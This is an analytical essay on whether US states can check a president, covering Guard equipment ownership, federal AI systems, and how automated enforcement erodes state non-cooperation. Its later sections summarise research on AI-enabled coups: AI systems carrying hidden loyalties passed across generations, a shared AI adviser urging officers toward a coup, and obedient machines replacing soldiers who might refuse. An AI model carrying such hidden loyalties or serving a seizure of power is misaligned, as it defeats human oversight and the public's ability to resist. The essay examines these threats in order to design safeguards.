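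If state B resists with probability p, state A can expect 7p + 4(1 − p) points from resisting and a certain 5 from giving way, so A does better by resisting when p is above one-third. The president gains 6 points if the states fail to combine and loses 4 if they succeed, so he will encroach unless he thinks the chance of joint resistance is at least 60 per cent. If he believes that each state would resist with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of the other, he will put the chance of both resisting at 49 per cent. He will then encroach, even though each state probably would have resisted.

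Having many independent governors helps check a president when one governor's refusal is enough. But if several states must resist together, each additional state required makes resistance less likely to succeed.

An important difference between non-cooperation and counterforce is that a state can refuse to cooperate on its own. Illinois did not need another state's help to get a court order against the deployment of its Guard, and a state can withhold its police from a national programme without waiting for its neighbours. If A can protect its powers by resisting alone, it has 7 points instead of 4 in the top right-hand box, and resisting is its best choice whatever B does. No single state is likely to win an armed contest with the national government, so counterforce requires much more trust between governors. A lawsuit still works only if the president obeys judges.

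### How a president can split the states

A president who understands this game has no reason to encroach on both states at once. If he encroaches only on A, B has lost nothing, and it ends up with 8 points if it stays out and 7 if it helps. A therefore expects no help and gives way, and the president gains 3 points without risk.

B has a reason to help A only if it thinks about the future. We assume that defending A now would deter the president permanently, while abandoning A would leave some chance that he later takes 3 points from B. B loses 1 point by helping, so it does better to help if it thinks the chance of a later attack is greater than one in three.

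Party loyalty lowers a governor's estimate of the chance of being next. A governor from the president's party may put it at one in ten, so the expected loss from staying out is 0.3 points, compared with a loss of 1 point from helping. This helps explain Kaufman and colleagues' second condition, because opposition governors are more likely to believe that they will be next.

Favours from the president give B more to lose by helping A. He could give B one of the 3 points he has taken from A, perhaps as disaster aid or a new military base, and keep the other 2. B would then have 9 points if it stayed out and 7 if it helped, so it would help only if it thought the chance of a later attack was above two in three. In October 2025 Governor Abbott of Texas went further than staying out when he agreed to the use of his state's guardsmen in Illinois.

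Governors can make themselves harder to divide by agreeing beforehand on what they will not accept. Weingast thought that constitutions work largely in this way, by giving people with different interests a shared idea of what counts as a violation. Clear rules help more than vague ones. Governors from both parties could probably recognise a breach of a rule against sending one state's troops into another without the second governor's consent, but they could argue for months about whether a president was "unable" to execute the laws. Hamilton expected state legislatures to write to one another about plots in the capital, which would also have helped each state learn what the others would do.

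De Figueiredo and Weingast warn that a national government may overwhelm the states, or that the states may take the federation's benefits without contributing their share. A national government strong enough to make the states contribute may also be strong enough to overwhelm them. Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) therefore proposes several imperfect safeguards, including courts, parties, voters and the structure of the national government itself. Courts can deal with violations too small to justify a major confrontation by the states, and voters can punish larger ones. On this view, state resistance works best when other institutions also object, as they did when Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election.

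The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. The president's loss if he fails, 4 points in the example, matters particularly when a leader is trying to stay in power illegally. A president who expects to lose office or go to prison anyway has less to lose by trying. If he would lose only 1 point by failing, he is deterred only if he believes joint resistance is at least 86 per cent likely. Federalism may therefore fail to deter a desperate president even if it keeps an ordinary one from overreaching.

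### What the data leave out

None of these datasets records who commands armed forces below the national level. Kaufman and colleagues classify countries as federal or unitary, and their measure of decentralisation covers regional authority in general. Michel counts which party holds each country's highest regional or local offices. His statistical controls include inflation and the share of people living in cities, but no measure of police or troops.

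Michel's broadest measure treats French regional presidents and Brazilian governors alike, although a Brazilian governor commands thousands of armed officers and a French regional president has no police force or soldiers. President Macron's party won none of the top offices in France's 2021 regional elections, so the measure counts them all as held by the opposition.

The sample of 105 democracies also excludes the armed confrontations. Prussia's came in 1932, long before the sample begins, and neither Yugoslavia nor Ethiopia was democratic enough to qualify. The statistics therefore neither support nor contradict Madison's claim that a state's armed men can deter a national leader. Michel's results concern the political value of holding office, and Gardner's argument covers every kind of resistance.

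A researcher could fill part of the gap by recording, for each federation and year, who commands the state forces, who may take them over and who pays for them. But only four federations backslid between 1974 and 2021, so such a study would struggle, as the existing one does, to separate the effect of those rules from chance.

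## What AI the American states have and who can withdraw it

Governors command National Guard soldiers whose aircraft, radios and pay come mostly from the federal government, while state and local police buy much of their technology from private companies. The capability gap, meaning the difference between the AI, weapons and data available to the federal government and those available to the states, therefore depends partly on what these suppliers would do in a dispute between the two. For the National Guard, this is fairly clear from budgets and statutes. Police data systems are harder to trace, and outsiders know little about how well federal agencies' own software works.

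### Who owns the Guard's equipment

All military property that the federal government issues to the National Guard "remains the property of the United States" under the U.S. Code's *Accountability for property issued to the National Guard*. In *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived manual, the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to read "military property" broadly, as anything the military uses or consumes. That definition would probably cover laptops and software as well as rifles.

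The Army National Guard had 1,403 aircraft in fiscal year 2025, according to NGAUS (2026), the Guard's professional association. When governors use federal equipment in floods and fires, the states must repay the maintenance costs, which total about $28 million a year. The money goes to the Treasury rather than to the units that wore out the equipment. In *State Active Duty Reimbursement*, NGAUS asks Congress to change this.

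The Minnesota Department of Military Affairs, which supports a Guard of more than 13,000 people, gets 95 per cent of its total budget from the federal government. The federal money is between $500 million and $700 million a year, and most of it never passes through the state's accounts. Spending through those accounts is forecast at only about $125 million for fiscal year 2026, and three-quarters of that is also federal money. The state pays the full cost of just 36 of the department's 375 posts.

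Other states have similar arrangements. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1410*, a 2026 budget bill, lists $119.8 million of federal spending on guardsmen for information only, because the state does not handle the money. In Oregon, the federal government pays for buying and maintaining all the Guard's equipment, according to the Oregon Legislature. The State of Wisconsin explains in a budget request that the Pentagon also authorises which units a state may have. A governor therefore could not create a new drone or cyber unit within the Guard without the Pentagon's approval.

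The Pentagon may soon have even more say over the Guard's equipment. Congress has traditionally directed a separate fund for Guard and Reserve equipment, but the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would move it into the Pentagon's spending plan. Some lawmakers warned that this could leave gaps in equipment, according to *Guard, Reserve Sound Alarm That Readiness Strained in Defense Budget Talks* (2026). General Nordhaus told them that the Guard makes up 20 per cent of the joint force and operates on less than 4 per cent of the department's budget.

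### Drones that a governor may fly

Because the Pentagon owns the drones, it can limit how states use them. According to the Department of Defense's *Expedited Review of National Guard Requests* (2021), a report to Congress, governors may let their Guards fly federal drones weighing less than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) for disaster assessment and search and rescue. The guardsmen must be on state active duty, the Pentagon must not need the drones itself, and nobody may use the sensors to target particular Americans without their consent. The state must notify the National Guard Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the Guard, within 24 hours.

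The governor needs the defence secretary's approval for any other state use of these drones. Larger models such as the Reaper and the Gray Eagle, which can carry missiles, need that approval for every state operation. A governor who wanted to watch a protest with a hand-launched federal drone would therefore need permission from a member of the president's cabinet.

These rules come from a 2018 Department of Defense memorandum, the first to let governors approve any use of federal drones. Under it, the department normally charges for drone support to civil authorities (Department of Defense, 2018). Congress has pressed for faster decisions. In December 2023 it gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue new guidance and asked him to explain any rule stricter than those for other aircraft, according to the U.S. Code's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. It is unclear whether the department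 has issued that guidance, so the 2018 limits may have changed.

A state can avoid the Pentagon's approval rules by buying its own drones, although federal aviation law still applies. Small drones are cheap, and guardsmen are learning to use them. In an Oklahoma exercise, soldiers attacked and defended trenches while drones dropped tennis balls in place of explosives. The Oklahoma Guard is also developing drones and defences against them with Oklahoma State University, according to NGAUS's *Drone Awakening*. Some of that expertise could stay at the university even if the Pentagon took its equipment back.

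Stopping someone else's drone is legally harder. Drones have flown over Guard bases in New York and Tennessee, sometimes disrupting operations at the New York base. A federal statute lets the defence secretary authorise members of the armed forces to stop drones that threaten certain military sites. But as Lawfare points out, that authority does not cover guardsmen in Title 32 status, who are under their governor's command. They would presumably be covered if the president federalised them.

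### Cyber units and shared defences

*Command Responsibility at Home* (Humpal, 2026) reports that several states formed Guard cyber teams after ransomware attacks on hospitals and local governments. The states spend very little on these teams. Minnesota's governor asked for $353,000 in fiscal year 2026 and $397,000 a year after that to sustain the state's cyber coordination cell, which helps the Guard respond to digital threats. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of what Washington spends on the Minnesota Guard.

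Maryland has a much larger project, but it depends on the federal military. The state's Air National Guard lost its main flying mission in September 2025 and is becoming a major cyber operations centre. It will work with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, at Fort Meade, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Maryland may gain skilled people whom the governor can call on in an emergency, but the president could federalise them, and their most sensitive tools probably belong to Cyber Command.

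Humpal, an Air Force officer who teaches at the Air Force Academy, wants governors to make cyber defence a standing Guard mission. He also suggests creating small cyber units in state defense forces, which would stay under state control if the president called up the Guard. Their legal protection from federal control may be weaker than he assumes, given the Supreme Court's footnote in *Perpich*, but a president would gain little by federalising small volunteer units that do work such as repairing hospital computers.

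The states have already lost federal funding for one shared defence. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, run by a non-profit organisation, used the money to send state and local governments free warnings about cyber attacks. When the funding ended in September 2025, the centre began charging for membership. Large states can afford the fees more easily than small towns, whose networks are often the easiest to attack.

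### Cameras, faces and driving records

State and local police rely less on the Pentagon than the Guard does. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that read number plates, and its software lets police departments that agree to share records search one another's. In 2025 it emerged that local officers had searched the system for immigration cases. That August the company acknowledged having run a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection and paused its federal pilots. Illinois's secretary of state found that the company had given the agency access to Illinois data despite a state law limiting such use.

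A police department can turn off data sharing, which is a simple and lawful form of non-cooperation. But someone has to check the settings, and an officer in another state who has access can still run a search for a federal agent. The states also buy from some of the same companies as the federal government. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the internet, has sold its service to local police and to ICE.

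States hold some valuable records, including driving licences, and have had mixed success in withholding them from federal agencies. New York passed a law in 2019 that let undocumented immigrants get licences and restricted immigration agencies' access to the records. In February 2020 the Department of Homeland Security responded by barring New Yorkers from programmes that speed travellers through border checks. New York kept its law, and the department dropped the ban in July, more than five months later, after admitting that it had made inaccurate statements in court.

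### What the federal agencies run

The Pentagon's best-known AI system is Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help officers identify possible targets. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies its main software, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on that contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Google.

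Palantir also works for ICE, which gave it about $30 million in April 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officials choose whom to deport and track each case. ICE agents can use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare a person's face with government records.

Contracts show that these systems exist and roughly what they cost, but contain little about how agents use them. The public does not know how many arrests in Minneapolis or elsewhere began with a software recommendation, how often the recommendations were wrong, or whether the military has used Maven in any domestic deployment.

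### Access to the strongest models

Any paying customer, including a state agency, can use most commercial AI models, but not the most capable tools for attacking and defending computer systems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities (Axios 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). If that group includes a federal agency but no state agency, state officials will have weaker tools for protecting elections, hospitals and power grids than the federal agency has.

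OpenAI has a good safety reason for the limit, because the same abilities could help criminals break into those systems. But a private company now decides which governments get the strongest tools, and the federal government could pressure it over whom it admits.

Open-weight models are the main alternative. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers, where nobody can switch it off remotely. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A state with the staff and computers to use open-weight models therefore does not have to settle for much older technology.

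The states have little computing power of their own for police or National Guard use. Empire AI, a New York consortium of universities launched with more than $400 million in public and private money, runs a computing centre in Buffalo for academic research. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, also provided for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, and building the cluster would need further money. Neither project is intended for police or the Guard, though a state could presumably redirect its own computing centre in an emergency. A state that rents cloud servers instead depends on another supplier.

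| What a state uses | Who owns or supplies it | Who could withdraw or restrict it | What the state would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard aircraft, vehicles and radios | Federal government | The Pentagon | Equipment in its armouries, until parts run out |
| Guard drones | Federal government | The Pentagon | Drones that the state bought |
| Guard networks and software | Mostly the federal government | The Pentagon, possibly from a distance | State-owned computers and the guardsmen's skills |
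| Police cameras and databases | Private companies | The company | Its own records, if it kept copies |
| Commercial AI models | AI companies | The company | Open-weight models |
| Open-weight AI models | Published by developers | Nobody, once the state has a copy | The model, if it has computers to run it |

An administrator in Washington can close a guardsman's network account without anyone in the state agreeing. In Slovenia in 1990, by contrast, the Yugoslav army could disarm the Territorial Defence only if local staff handed over the weapons, and a minority refused. It is not publicly known how much of a state's Guard equipment would stop working if the Pentagon closed its guardsmen's accounts, or how quickly.

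### Federal pressure on state AI laws

The federal executive has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI companies. Congress declined to block state AI laws in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against doing so. According to *Federalism Flashpoints* (Bibby, 2025), a draft presidential order that leaked that November would have created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and let the Commerce Department withhold broadband grants. The draft singled out California's SB 53 and a Colorado law on bias in automated decisions, on the grounds that such laws burden interstate business and may violate free speech by forcing companies to disclose information.

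In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that directed agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws and tied federal funding, including broadband money, to states' AI policies (Ko and Stroud 2026, *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*). A White House framework in March 2026 left out the explicit funding threats and promised that states could still protect consumers and children, but it did not rescind the order.

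Ko and Stroud argue that the pressure works even when no court strikes down a law. In Utah, a bill on AI developers' safety and transparency passed a committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. In Arizona, legislators lost interest in a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media after the order came out. xAI sued over Colorado's law, citing the order, and the Justice Department joined the suit.

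The Utah case is better evidence than the Arizona one. Ko and Stroud took part in the early Arizona discussions, and proposals at that stage often fail for many reasons. They accept that states are still passing many AI laws, but argue that laws aimed at the developers of the strongest models stall. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

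A state could challenge a funding threat in court. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the federal government may not coerce states into joining a new programme by threatening large existing grants. But the case concerned conditions Congress had written into a statute. Ko and Stroud doubt that the doctrine fits pressure from the executive alone, which can change a legislature's mind before there is anything to litigate.

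None of these measures prevents a state from buying AI for its police. But they suggest that the federal executive is willing to use money meant for one purpose, such as rural internet, to influence state policy on another. It could try the same against a state that restricts access to its number plate records.

### Suppliers that set limits on governments

Companies can also refuse to serve a government or restrict what it does with their products. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Maven after thousands of employees protested. In 2020 Amazon stopped letting police use its facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to US police until Congress regulated the technology. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its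 servers.

These refusals had limited effects because government buyers had other suppliers. Maven continued without Google and became much larger, and police could buy facial recognition from Clearview. A company's limit on the Pentagon is also a compliance-dependent check, since it works only while the company's managers are willing to lose the business. The few companies that build the strongest models would be harder to replace if several refused together, but each would be tempted to take the contracts the others gave up.

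State governments buy much less than the Pentagon, so a large AI company in a dispute with a governor would lose little by withdrawing its services. States have more leverage over the companies that sell to police. Cities and counties are Flock's main customers, and some, including Evanston, Illinois, ended their contracts in 2025 after learning how federal agents had used the data.

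## If the national government automates enforcement and the states do not

When Evanston ended its camera contract, federal agents lost a quick way of finding people there and had to use slower ones. The lost time matters because the agency is short of officers. If machines did much of the work, a state or city that refused to help would hinder the national government far less.

No government is known to have automated a whole police force or army, so the evidence comes from cases where people did the work, and the calculations below use assumed values.

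### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the risk most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The report notes that even a dictator needs other people to fight and administer for him, and that soldiers have often refused to join coups. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers and officials would let a leader replace them with machines that obey only him.

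The report describes three routes to a coup. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and their builders might never settle whether his orders or the law come first. A company executive could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that each generation passes on to the next. Or a few people could keep the strongest tools for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

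Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming a plot, since governments might automate for ordinary reasons such as saving money or keeping up with rival countries. They argue that police and soldiers tie a government to its people in two ways. A government cannot do too much harm to the communities its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Individuals and whole units can also refuse orders. Automation would weaken both ties, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

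*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a law professor's lecture republished by the Institute for Law & AI, is more concerned with civilian officials. Presidents have never been able to supervise the nearly three million federal employees, who can delay, misread or quietly resist instructions. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein thinks an AI model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his preferences, which would give him the control that presidents have lacked.

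Rozenshtein also describes "perfect enforcement". In his example, one system identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and orders action against each of them, and ICE officers carry out the orders. Congress wrote harsh penalties assuming that agencies would pursue only the serious cases, so enforcing every violation would make the law much more severe than Congress intended.

None of these writers asks what governors could do about it. Forethought does not discuss state governments or the National Guard. It recommends sharing powerful AI with auditors, legislators and, for some capabilities, foreign governments, but does not list a federation's member states. Kulveit and colleagues use "states" to mean nations, and they treat police and soldiers as a single apparatus under one government. Rozenshtein mentions state police once, as customers of Clearview AI.

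### Why separate command helps less against machines

Federalism looks like a good answer to the coup argument. A president who replaced every federal soldier and official with obedient machines would not have replaced any state troopers, county prosecutors or election clerks. Ten soldiers could take over Ghana because it had one centre of power, but fifty governors would still hold office after a coup in Washington.

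State forces have often succeeded because somebody on the national side refused an order. Governor Brizola's police gave Brazilian generals time to change sides in 1961, and Slovenian soldiers deserted from the Yugoslav army in 1991. In both cases state resistance gave national soldiers a reason and time to reconsider. Machines that obeyed a single commander would not desert or change sides, so the states would lose this part of the check even if all their own officers stayed loyal.

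The president could also take over machines, such as drones that the Pentagon owns, more easily than people, who can refuse to report for duty. In 1957 the Army worried about how many Arkansas guardsmen would report.

State forces would be less separate, too, if they all bought their AI from the same few companies. Forethought warns that if military officers came to rely on one AI system for advice, the person who controlled it could have every copy tell them to support a coup. The same could happen to governors. If ten governors each had an even chance of giving way, the chance that all ten would do so is about one in a thousand if they decided independently, but one in two if they all followed the same adviser. A flaw in shared software could also let one attacker disable many police forces at once.

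### How many agents twenty cities would take

Federal agencies had enough officers to overwhelm Minneapolis in January 2026, but they could not have done the same everywhere. Automation would change that. If a surge in one city takes N agents and AI does a share s of their work, surges in twenty cities take 20 × N × (1 − s) agents. The table sets N at 3,000, roughly the number of agents involved in Operation Metro Surge at its height.

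| Share of the work done by AI (s) | Agents needed for 20 cities | As a share of the 133,798 federal officers counted in 2023 | Cities that 3,000 agents could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 45% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 45,000 | 34% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 22% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 12,000 | 9% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 2% | 20 |

Without AI, twenty surges would take almost half of all federal officers, most of whom have other work to do. If AI did 80 per cent of the work, the surges would take 12,000, about the number of federal officers whose main job is patrol or police response. Automating the last part of the work matters most, since raising AI's share from 80 to 95 per cent would let the same number of officers cover four times as many cities.

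A state's refusal to help loses value at the same rate. Suppose a city's police would have done two-thirds of the work if they had cooperated. Without AI, their refusal forces the national government to find 2,000 more agents for that city. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, the government needs only 400 more, even though the city withholds as many officers as before.

The maximum s depends on the kind of work. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system now do what once took 2,000, which would make s 0.99. But those people analyse images, whereas an agent in Minneapolis has to drive to a house, wait outside, make an arrest and deal with a crowd. If finding people and doing the paperwork made up 40 per cent of the work, and AI did all of that and nothing else, s would be 0.4 and twenty cities would still need 36,000 agents.

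The Minneapolis figures suggest that better information could save more time than this. The 3,000 agents there made at least 3,789 arrests in ten weeks, little more than one each. Good software could reduce the time they must have spent searching and waiting, but not the time they spent dealing with protesters.

Automating only the search for violators could strengthen the states. A system that found every visa overstay would identify far more people than ICE could arrest, so the agency would need local police more than before. If the penalty needed no arrest, for example if agencies cancelled work permits or stopped payments through national databases, the president would avoid this problem and state non-cooperation would protect people less. India's government did something similar without AI when it moved citizenship applications to its own website.

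### Numbers against a technological multiplier

Researchers often study conflict with a contest function, a formula that converts each side's resources into a chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total strength. Applied to a federation, it looks like this:

National government's chance = (m × F) ÷ (m × F + G)

F is the number of national personnel, G is the number of state personnel, and the multiplier m is how many state personnel one national soldier or officer can match with the help of machines. The formula is only an illustration, because nobody has measured m and real fights also depend on terrain, supplies and morale. The table applies it to three of the earlier force comparisons, using the upper end of Madison's range.

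| Multiplier (m) | Madison's militia (20 state personnel per national one) | State and local police against federal officers (5.9) | All forces today, with governors commanding the Guard (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 54% |
| 5 | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| 20 | 50% | 77% | 96% |

The two sides are evenly matched when the multiplier equals the states' advantage in numbers, so a multiplier of 20 offsets the entire numerical advantage of Madison's militia. Some versions of the formula square each side's strength, which raises the stronger side's chance of winning. Squaring does not change the multiplier at which the sides are even, but at a multiplier of 20 it raises the national government's chance against the police from 77 to 92 per cent.

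Deterrence would fail before the two sides were evenly matched. With the gains and losses in the earlier two-state example, a president would act if he thought his chance of success was above 40 per cent. A multiplier of just under 4 would give him that chance against all the country's police.

The formula also shows how refusals can affect the president's decision. Suppose that only 65 per cent of national personnel obeyed an order to oppose state forces, the share that the Army's 1957 survey indicated for the Arkansas Guard. A multiplier of 5 would then give the president a 36 per cent chance against the police, and he would hold back. With machines that always obeyed, the same multiplier would give him a 46 per cent chance, and he would act, even though no weapon had become more powerful.

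Ethiopia's drones probably multiplied its army's strength greatly when Tigrayan trucks were on open roads, and much less in the mountains. A police force defending a city would be less vulnerable to drones than the trucks but more vulnerable than forces in the mountains, and its officers would also have families in the city.

### Court orders and prosecutions

A state does not need its own AI to go to court. But a ruling works only if the executive obeys it, and ICE often disobeyed rulings in Minnesota.

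A court ruling can still take effect after a president defies it, because the officers and soldiers carrying out his orders have to decide whether to continue, and some may stop. An automated system would continue unless its builders had made it treat court orders as binding. Automation could therefore remove this fallback, which was never needed in the National Guard cases of 2025.

An executive that wanted to obey court orders could do so more easily with automated enforcement. When a judge orders 3,000 agents to stop a practice, each of them has to hear about the order and comply. A change to an automated system reaches every copy, and an auditor could test whether it had worked. The system's records would also be better evidence than an officer's memory, though federal agencies would hold them, as the FBI held the evidence about Renee Good's death.

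Rozenshtein also points out that some automated operations finish in seconds or minutes, before Congress or a court can respond. California won its first ruling within days but waited almost seven months to get its last guardsmen back. If a system cancelled a million work permits overnight, people would lose their jobs before a state could file a complaint. Judges might also accept the automation itself. Rozenshtein suggests that a system that treated identical violations identically, and made fewer mistakes than officers do, could satisfy equal protection and due process.

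State prosecutors need a defendant they can reach. Minnesota could charge Christian Castro because one identifiable man had fired through a door, and Texas still kept him out of Minnesota's reach for months. If a machine had fired, prosecutors would have had to find the person who ordered or approved its instructions, who might work in Washington or for a contractor in another state. They would then have had to prove what that person intended and overcome Supremacy Clause immunity. Courts have rarely had to decide how the "necessary and proper" test applies to someone who set up a machine weeks before it acted.

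### Why automation may be slower or less decisive than this

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks it described depended on AI far more capable than existed then, and it did not expect full automation to happen overnight. Rozenshtein thinks existing tools are enough for what he describes, or will be within a few years. These views are compatible because software can read officials' memos long before robots can replace soldiers. Rozenshtein reports that federal uses of generative AI, which produces text and images, increased ninefold in a year. The increase reflects quick adoption but does not measure how much work the software does.

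Slow deployment would help the states only if they used the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid technological change, describes institutions falling behind technology because people and official timetables do not speed up with the machines. During the pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' notice. National agencies and states both face this problem, but a president can direct agencies that are already funded, while the Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year.

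Physical work will probably need people for longer than office work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. But it says robots need significant progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a president would need human officers to make most arrests, and those officers could refuse.

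Even with access to good models, the states could fall far behind the national government if AI progress speeds up. Open-weight models lag by four months, which is a small gap at the recent pace of progress. But Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI. He gives a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after that point, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text, from ChatGPT. A gap of roughly that size could then separate a state's four-month-old model from the national government's.

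Presidents can use open-weight models too. Rozenshtein notes that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit in the Trump administration, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about downsizing. Meta could not have withdrawn the model because it had already published its weights.

The states may not need to match the national government's technology, however. If their own machines multiply the strength of their personnel by k, then keeping the president's chance of winning down to 40 per cent requires k to equal 1.5 × m divided by the states' advantage in numbers. If m, the national multiplier, is 20 and all the country's police resist, k has to be only about 5. If one-fifth of the police resist, k has to be about 25, which is higher than m. States can therefore use weaker technology than the president's if they act together, but a state on its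 own would need better technology.

A state needs much less to refuse cooperation. Encryption that protects its records from criminals also protects them from a federal agency, at least until someone finds a flaw in it.

### Rules for the national government's machines

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several developers, so that no single company could use a hidden loyalty to control all the forces. It adds that the contractors must not all build on one developer's models. This would protect against a disloyal executive at one company or a hacker who knew its weaknesses, but it would not restrain a president whom every supplier's system openly obeyed.

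Shared control deals with that problem more directly. Forethought suggests that lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would need the cooperation of many officers to use a large number of them. Alternatively, using a large group could require approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Both designs preserve people's ability to refuse orders, which automation would otherwise remove.

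Congress has already set conditions for calling up the Guard, and it could make a governor's consent one of the approvals required before autonomous weapons operate in a state. But a simple veto would have helped Governor Faubus keep Black pupils out of Little Rock's Central High School. A better rule would accept the approval of either the governor or a federal judge. Eisenhower had a court order to enforce when he sent paratroopers to Little Rock, and Trump had none when he sent guardsmen to Los Angeles. In an emergency too sudden for a judge, such as a mob storming a courthouse, the president could still send people instead. Presidents would probably argue that the rule interfered with their power as commander-in-chief, and the courts might agree.

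More tentatively, Forethought proposes that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving only human soldiers to deal with a domestic uprising. This would help the states most, because it would keep human soldiers in the kind of confrontation that Brizola won. But the proposal allows such weapons against foreign invaders, and politicians use the word "invasion" loosely, as Governor Abbott did in 2024. The rule would also still let agencies use AI to watch people and choose whom to arrest.

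Many proposals would have AI systems obey the law and refuse orders to break it. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has settled what a system should do when authorities disagree about what the law is. Authorities nearly always disagree about this in a dispute between a president and a governor, and even federal appeals courts disagreed about Trump's use of the National Guard in 2025. A leader with good AI advice might also find a legal loophole that human soldiers would reject but an AI system that applied the law literally would accept.

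A narrower rule might work better. An automated system could obey any court order in force and, if a state disputed an instruction on which no court had ruled, refuse to take any irreversible action under it. Delay would then work against the national government, as it does when it cannot order state officers to help. The rule would protect states only as well as the courts did, and in 1932 a German court left the national government in control of Prussia after it had removed the state's ministers.

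These rules may be hard to adopt or enforce. Rozenshtein points out that a president can veto limits on his own power, interpret laws narrowly or classify a system so that outsiders cannot examine it. Officials assigned to review a machine's decisions may approve them all. Forethought sees some promise in contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But the government can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did after Google left Maven.

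### What AI the states should have

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, within countries as well as between them. Forethought would set different access rules for different capabilities. It would share planning and strategy tools widely, and give the strongest cyber tools first to people protecting critical systems. It would keep military capabilities from spreading but have several government bodies oversee them.

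State governments have a good claim to the first two kinds because they help protect critical systems. They run elections and hospitals and oversee many of the water systems that hackers might attack. Giving them access on the same terms as federal agencies would be a small burden for developers. This access would carry some risk because a tool that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, and Forethought wants several parties to monitor its use. States could also keep up in legal work. A national government with cheap AI lawyers could sue hundreds of counties at once, and the counties could answer with commercial models.

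Weapons are different, because the argument about obedient machines also applies to governors. A governor with automated police would no longer need troopers willing to carry out his orders. Journalists and auditors also watch state governments less closely than the national government. A local autocrat could use cameras and face recognition to find his opponents before they organised, and federal officials might learn of the abuse late.

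Human officers do not reliably protect against such a governor either. The Arkansas guardsmen obeyed Faubus, and if the state had been able to match the national army, Eisenhower might have hesitated to send troops. In the contest formula, a larger k gives the same protection to a governor who violates his residents' rights as to one who defends them.

States can reduce this danger by choosing tools that add little to their power over residents, such as software that repairs networks, preserves evidence or drafts legal arguments. The distinction is not always clear, since the traffic cameras that helped Minnesota prosecute Gregory Morgan also record everyone else on the road.

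State legislatures could also apply the rules proposed for the national government to their own police, without waiting for Congress. They could ban the use of autonomous weapons against residents, require several people to approve large surveillance operations, and mandate records that a court could inspect. The records should go to judges rather than federal agencies, which might use them to find the people a state was protecting. These limits would somewhat weaken a state in a confrontation with Washington, but its officers could still refuse an order from the governor.
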